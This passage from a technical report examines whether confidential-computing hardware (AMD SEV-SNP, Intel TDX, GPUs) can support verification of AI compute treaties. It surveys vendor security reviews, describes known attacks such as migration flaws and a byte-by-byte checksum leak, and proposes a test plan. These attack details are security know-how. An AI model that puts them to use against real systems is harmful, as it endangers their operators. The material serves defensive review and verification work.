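The commercial argument also has a limit, as Gloria Z acknowledges. A company gains little from securing its service against a state with access to the building. Customers may pay for protection from a curious administrator, but few would pay for a slower server that can withstand attacks by a government laboratory.

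#### Doing without trusted chips

*A system overview* recommends that researchers largely give up on AI chips that two rival states could both trust. It cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. It also says that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with very simple chips.

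The draft's alternative assumes that every complex chip may be working for the other side:

1. Simple network taps hash all the traffic into and out of a group of AI servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data.
2. The verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover brings the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
3. At least three computers in the room, trusted respectively by the prover, the verifier and a third party, check the hashes and recompute the work.
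4. The room releases a short verdict only if all the computers agree. Optical splitters give both sides an identical copy of everything that leaves.

A fast AI chip can do the heavy computing in step 3 even if nobody trusts it. A small trusted computer sends the chip the inputs but not the answer that the prover declared. Because the chip can't copy that answer, it has to do the calculation to produce a matching result.

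The room also avoids the trade-off in running an audit on several makes of TEE, where each extra make is another place the secret could leak from. A compromised computer in the room may obtain the secret, but it cannot send it out, because its output would then differ from that of the other computers. It could still signal a single bit by deliberately causing a mismatch, so the two sides would need to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

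None of the attacks on TEEs would break this design, because it does not use attestation as evidence. It depends on guards, inspected cables and the assumption that no data gets around the taps. It also puts the verifier's equipment inside the prover's most sensitive buildings, which a military might not allow. The draft's goals are to keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, ideally below 1%, and to use parts already on sale. Researchers have built some of the components but not the complete system.

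### Would a modest chance of detection deter a cheater?

*A system overview* argues that verification does not have to stop every attack. A state that secretly breaks a treaty wants to stay hidden, and one failure could expose it. Following work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, the draft says that cheating does not pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost to the cheater of being caught and *G* is the expected gain. If so, a verifier can manage with random checks.

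Random checks can be very effective against repeated cheating. Suppose the verifier recomputes one workload in every 1,000. If the cheater runs *k* forbidden workloads, the chance that the verifier picks at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)*ᵏ*

This is 0.1% for a single workload, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000.

The calculation assumes that checking a forbidden workload always exposes it. If a check does so only with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − 0.001*d*)*ᵏ*. A forgery that passes every check makes *d* zero, so the verifier catches nothing, however many workloads it samples. Tests of BreakFAST and Mior showed that attacks on TEEs can be this reliable. A state could practise on its own copies of the equipment until an attack worked every time before using it on a monitored machine.

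The draft acknowledges this danger but argues that the attacker would have to defeat several independent layers at once, every time. That argument is reasonable for a system that combines taps, recomputation and guards, but not for one that relies on TEEs alone. Keeping old records also helps, because a cheater cannot test their methods against analysis software that the verifier has not yet written.

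A cheater may also pass off a failed check as a fault. If a system made 3 million checks a day and one in a million failed by accident, it would raise three false alarms a day, and a real violation could hide among them. Deterrence depends on the chance that other states accept the evidence and act on it. If the verifier had a 50% chance of detecting a violation but only a 20% chance of then convincing anyone that it was deliberate, the chance of doing both would be 10%. The draft therefore recommends that both sides agree in advance on steps for investigating a mismatch until they can attribute it to error or malice.

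If the effective chance of being caught is 10%, the punishment must be more than ten times as large as the gain the cheater hopes for. Sanctions might be enough to deter cheating for a small commercial lead, but they might not deter a government that believed a secret model would give it a decisive military advantage, since it might also expect to be too powerful to punish afterwards.

Longer violations are also more likely to be detected. If each day of hidden work carries an independent 2% chance of detection, the 116-day hidden training run calculated earlier would have about a 90% chance of being detected. Someone who used an approved model for a forbidden purpose on a single afternoon would have only a 2% chance of being caught.

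## What an independent examination of the stack would need to cover

Cloud companies have already examined parts of SEV-SNP and TDX together with the chip makers. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) tested the firmware behind SEV-SNP for Google. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) did the same for the first version of TDX, before Intel released it. *Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel on Intel® TDX1.5* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) examined version 1.5 for Microsoft, and Swidowski and colleagues (2025) examined it again for Google.

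| Reviewers | Subject | Length | Access | Flaws | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | SEV-SNP firmware on Milan | Several months | Source code, production chips | 19 | Physical attacks; repeated reading of ciphertext |
| Aktas and colleagues | TDX 1.0 | Nine months | Source code, design documents | 10 | Microcode, hardware, SGX |
| Hania and colleagues | TDX 1.5 | Four months | Source code, an emulator they wrote | 6 | MCHECK, SGX |
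| Swidowski and colleagues | TDX 1.5 | Five months | Source code, a TDX server | 5 | MCHECK, SGX, leaks through memory access patterns |

The figure of 19 comes from Forshaw (2022), who announced the AMD review. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) reports 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions from the latest Intel review, in addition to the five vulnerabilities.

MCHECK is the Intel code that checks whether the BIOS has set up the machine safely. Intel delivers it encrypted, inside microcode updates. Google's first team could study only its documentation. Microsoft's team left MCHECK out, although everything they reviewed depends on it, and Google's second team could not get the source code. So none of the three TDX reviews inspected the code that guards against the kind of start-up attack that researchers have found on AMD's chips.

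All four teams worked for companies that rent out CVMs on these chips. They had far better access than university researchers usually get, and they found and published serious flaws. But the chip maker decided what they could see, and Intel set the publication date for the latest review.

### What the reviews found and missed

The most serious flaw found by each review of TDX 1.5 let a host take over or impersonate a CVM, and several of these flaws involved live migration, which moves a running CVM to another server. A helper CVM holds the keys that protect the moving CVM's data in transit, including its launch measurement. Hania and colleagues found that a host could supply its own helper, export a malicious CVM, swap in the measurement of a legitimate program and import the result on the same machine. The TDX module would then issue a genuine report with a false measurement. Intel changed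 the report so that it reveals the malicious helper.

Google's team later found another vulnerability in the same migration code. The host interrupts the module while it is importing a CVM and calls the function that sets up a new one. In that call, the host requests debugging and includes an error that the module detects only after switching debugging on. The module then rejects the call but leaves debugging on, so the host can read the entire CVM when the import resumes. Intel has fixed this, and Google says it had never enabled live migration for its customers. The critical TDX flaws that Kovacs reported in November 2026 suggest that two reviews with full access to the module's source code had missed some flaws.

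The AMD review came close to several later attacks. The team imitated a hostile plug-in card with a programmable device that can send any message over PCIe. The secure processor accepted an address that led to a device instead of memory, so the team placed a CVM's context page on their own device, which then returned a false value for whether debugging was allowed. AMD changed the firmware to check that the routing was locked and that every address led to memory. But researchers later demonstrated Fabricked on a newer generation, and AMD attributed it to firmware that did not verify the lock. It is unclear why the check was missing or incomplete, but AMD might have caught the problem by repeating a test for it on every new generation.

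The team also tested an old instruction that discards the contents of the caches. The instruction discarded nothing while SEV-SNP was on, so they recorded no flaw. A year later, CacheWarp used it to make CVMs lose data they had written. The review also listed memory modules as "implicitly trusted", and BadRAM broke that assumption in 2024. A new examination could start with what earlier reviewers excluded or tested only once.

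### The parts and their tests

A complete examination would cover eight parts:

| Part | Question | Access needed | Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory encryption | Does the processor detect old or misdirected data? | A server, interposers, the encryption design | Replay data, drop writes, redirect addresses | Every change stops the CVM | The CVM continues with stale data |
| Interconnect and boot firmware | Can the host change where protected requests go? | A list of all settings, start-up source code including MCHECK, a board that accepts any BIOS | Try every setting the host can reach, before and after the lock | No setting diverts a request | A request reaches the wrong place or an old copy |
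| Secure processor and fuses | Can an attacker run code on it or learn the root secret? | Boot ROM code, a map of the fuses, chips to destroy | Load old firmware, write to fuses, disturb the voltage | The chip refuses and the root stays hidden | The reviewers' code runs, or the root leaks |
| Key generation and custody | Who could sign for a chip that does not exist? | The factory, certificate servers, staff and records | Follow keys from creation to certificate; attempt a false certificate | No single person or system can | One insider or server can |
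| TDX module | Can any series of calls expose a CVM? | Source code, build tools, a TDX server | Review and fuzz the calls; rebuild the module | No leak, and the rebuilt module matches Intel's | A CVM leaks, or the modules differ |
| GPU firmware and links | Can the host, or someone on the wires, read or alter the work? | Firmware source code, register documentation, several linked GPUs | Change exposed registers and queues; tap the links | Only ciphertext appears, and tampering stops the work | Data is readable, or altered work continues |
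| Attestation software | Does the client accept false evidence? | Source code and acceptance rules | Send stale, relayed, empty and outdated reports | The client rejects them all | The client accepts one |
| Manufacture | Do the chips match the design? | Layout files, randomly chosen chips, factory records | Photograph the circuits and compare | Every difference has an explanation | An unexplained circuit |

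Current Intel and AMD servers are already known to fail the memory test, because DDRop makes protected software on both continue with stale data. Milan fails the fuse test because Shen and Qin extracted its root secret. Intel's start-up is still an open question. So is most GPU firmware, because the existing GPU studies had to work around closed software.

For the interconnect, reviewers need the vendor's list of settings more than they need extra testing time. The list would let them concentrate on the settings that affect routing, caching or access rights, rather than face what could be years of trial and error on a Zen 5 chip. They should also look for forgotten debugging features. In February 2026 AMD disclosed that a privileged attacker might be able to switch on a debug interface inside its EPYC chips, a flaw it rated 8.7 out of 10.

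An examination of key custody would mainly cover the people and facilities that handle the keys. In the best design, each chip would generate its own private key and send the factory only the public key, leaving no copy to steal. The vendor could still certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist. To make that harder to hide, it could publish every chip certificate in an append-only log, and inspectors could compare the number of certificates with the number of chips made.

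The TDX module needs repeated examination because Intel keeps adding features. A customer who never uses migration is still exposed to bugs in the migration code. Swidowski and colleagues recommend switches that turn off a feature for the whole machine, with their settings shown in the attestation report. They also found that a CVM gets no notice when the firmware beneath it changes, so nothing prompts it to request a new report. An examiner should check both whether an update works and how customers learn of it. On AMD machines, the secure processor's SEV firmware needs the same tests as the TDX module.

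Attestation software requires the least special access to examine. The WhatsApp audit found serious mistakes in it within 12 weeks, so it would be a sensible place for a small team to start.

### What each method can establish

Source review is good at finding faulty assumptions, such as that two functions will always be called in the right order. But the source code might not match the program that runs, and reviewing it shows nothing about the hardware underneath.

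Fuzzing feeds a program many malformed inputs and watches for crashes or broken rules. Cohen and colleagues built a fuzzer for AMD's secure processor that rediscovered several simple bugs they already knew about and found a new one, which let a hypervisor create CVMs that shared an identity number and therefore a memory key. Microsoft's team wrote an emulator, Cornelius, that runs the TDX module without TDX hardware, and published it so that others can fuzz the module too. However, an emulator cannot reveal faults in the real processor.

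Fuzzers also tend to miss cryptographic mistakes because these don't cause crashes. In one case, AMD's firmware computed a checksum over slightly more data than it should have, including leftovers from a victim's memory. The reviewers placed one unknown byte beside 15 known ones and tried the 256 possible values until the checksum matched. By repeating this one byte at a time, they could recover a CVM's entire memory. Finding the flaw took people who understood cryptography and read the code.

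#### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design or program obeys a stated rule in every case the model allows. Researchers have applied it to the messages between SEV-SNP guests and the secure processor. They proved most of the important secrecy and attestation properties, but found that the messages are not tied to a particular machine. This allows attacks that partly compromise the integrity of attestation reports.

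Proving properties of the finished code is harder. When Google's team ran the verification tool Frama-C on the TDX module, every memory error it flagged was a false alarm, because the tool handled the code's data layout incorrectly. The module is written in C, which lets code accidentally read past the end of a block of memory. Swidowski and colleagues say rewriting it in a safer language such as Rust would nearly eliminate such errors.

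A proof's guarantee also holds only when its assumptions are true. Someone could prove the TDX module free of errors, assuming that memory always returns the last value written. DDRop would still defeat the module, because the interposer makes that assumption false.

#### Red-teaming by the machine's owner

A red team tests a system's security by attacking it. For a treaty, the team should have what a dishonest prover would have: its own servers, control of the BIOS, a laboratory, and chips it is free to destroy. None of the four joint reviews worked under those conditions. University teams came closer when they built DDRop and TEE.fail, although they had much less money than a state.

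A failed attack is hard to interpret. Suppose a team disturbs a chip's voltage once a second and never gets its own code to run. If each attempt has a probability *p* of working, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after 100,000 failures the team can be fairly confident that *p* is below 3 in 100,000. But if *p* were 3 in 100,000, an attacker would still succeed after about 33,000 attempts on average, which would take about nine hours.

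To rule out an attack that takes an average time *T*, the team has to keep trying for about 3*T*. If the attack takes a year on average, that means three years of testing on one machine, or a month on 36 machines. Even then, the result covers only the kind of disturbance the team tried. A convincing pass would combine long testing with an argument from the design, for example that an attacker would need to cause several independent faults at once.

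### What AI has changed

Google's 2025 review included a measured trial of AI. The team asked Gemini to examine 97 functions of the TDX module for code that might leak data through transient execution, as Foreshadow did. The search took five hours and produced about 200 reports. People then spent about three days sorting them:

- Almost half were duplicates, and many others were harmless or impractical to exploit.
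- 16 described code that could potentially leak private memory.
- Of those 16, Intel had already fixed nine, and two were harmless on current processors.
- The remaining five were new. Intel accepted them and assigned three entries in the public vulnerability catalogue.

Only one report in 40 led to a new finding, but the five new findings were worth a few days' work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did less well on ordinary memory errors, where it sometimes missed a check on the previous line. It also handled the unusual threat model poorly and could not process the whole module and its specification at once. AI models in late 2026 may not have the same limits.

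The clearest case from 2026 is a UEFI flaw in EDK II, the open-source project on which most server firmware is based. The flaw dates from April 2008 and lets an attacker on the network overflow a block of memory while a machine boots over that network. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), a Gemini-based system flagged it in May, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the source code alone.

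The flaw then leaked, and attack code has appeared in three public repositories, though nobody has reported its use in a real attack. An attacker can reliably crash the machine, but needs to know the exact firmware build to run code. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

Two AI systems found the same long-standing mistake within about four months, so others could have found it too. This makes long embargoes riskier, because someone else is now more likely to find a flaw while the vendor keeps it secret and server makers prepare updates. AI can speed up finding and fixing flaws, but it does little to speed up a manufacturer's testing or an owner's decision to install a new BIOS.

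Both cases relied on source code. Vendors can run the same search on their own closed firmware, and some are starting to. Intel's *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing* describes plans to scan the company's firmware with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and to try the model on some hardware. Keeping the source code for MCHECK or GPU firmware secret therefore prevents outside reviewers from running an inexpensive test that a state could still run if it had stolen the code.

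### Open designs and real chips

OpenTitan is an open design for a complete small security chip, and Caliptra is an open design for a security block that companies build into larger processors. Both handle tasks such as checking firmware and protecting keys. Anyone can read their logic, simulate it and try to prove properties about it. This openness would have helped with some known failures. A reviewer who could read Milan's design might have noticed that firmware could write to the fuses, and a reviewer who could read AMD's microcode checks might have recognised the published example key.

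But these designs cover only part of the stack. A processor that contained Caliptra would still have its own memory encryption, internal network and main cores, and those could be closed and flawed.

An open design also does not prove what is inside a particular chip. A company turns the published logic into a physical layout, usually with closed tools, and adds parts such as memory and fuses that may not be open. A factory then makes the chip, and someone programs secrets into it. A mistake or deliberate change at any of these steps would not show up in the published design.

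Inspectors can look for changes by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing each under an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip, so they can inspect only a random sample.

As with random checks of workloads, a sample reveals widespread changes much more easily than rare ones. If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors must sample about 300 to have a 95% chance of including an altered one. If a single chip in a batch of 10,000 is altered, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Inspectors can miss an altered chip even when it is in the sample, if the only change is to the silicon's chemistry.

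Imaging is better at finding a back door in a whole product line than in one machine. It works best if the inspectors choose the sample after the factory has finished making the chips, and if both sides then guard the rest.

### Work under way

FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop on assurance and verification of AI development on 17 May 2026. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification could remove flaws from hardware and software. Quintus Kilbourn of Flashbots described supply-chain problems in confidential computing and ways to develop open hardware. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented methods for detecting tampering from a chip's physical properties, which might help with chips that inspectors cannot cut open.

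The organisers write that attestations from hardware in a data centre controlled by a hostile state are probably not enough on their own, and that current TEE systems generally do not suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An examination aimed at such models would have to cover the links between servers as well as those between GPUs.

The industry's own research funding is small. The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body, chose two of 35 proposals for awards of $45,500 each (*$91,000 in Grants*). David Oswald and Qifan Wang of Durham University will study whether timing or power measurements reveal users' prompts when a language model runs on a confidential GPU and reuses stored computations. Their study would start to fill a gap in knowledge of GPU side channels. Chenghong Wang of Indiana University is building a system that proves how a dataset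 was processed and which privacy rules applied.

Neither project examines start-up code, key custody or manufacture. For comparison, Google's latest TDX review had five authors and lasted five months. If all five had worked full time, $91,000 would have paid each about $3,600 a month, with nothing left for equipment. Examining all eight parts would need a much larger budget, and access that only the chip makers, or governments able to compel them, can provide.
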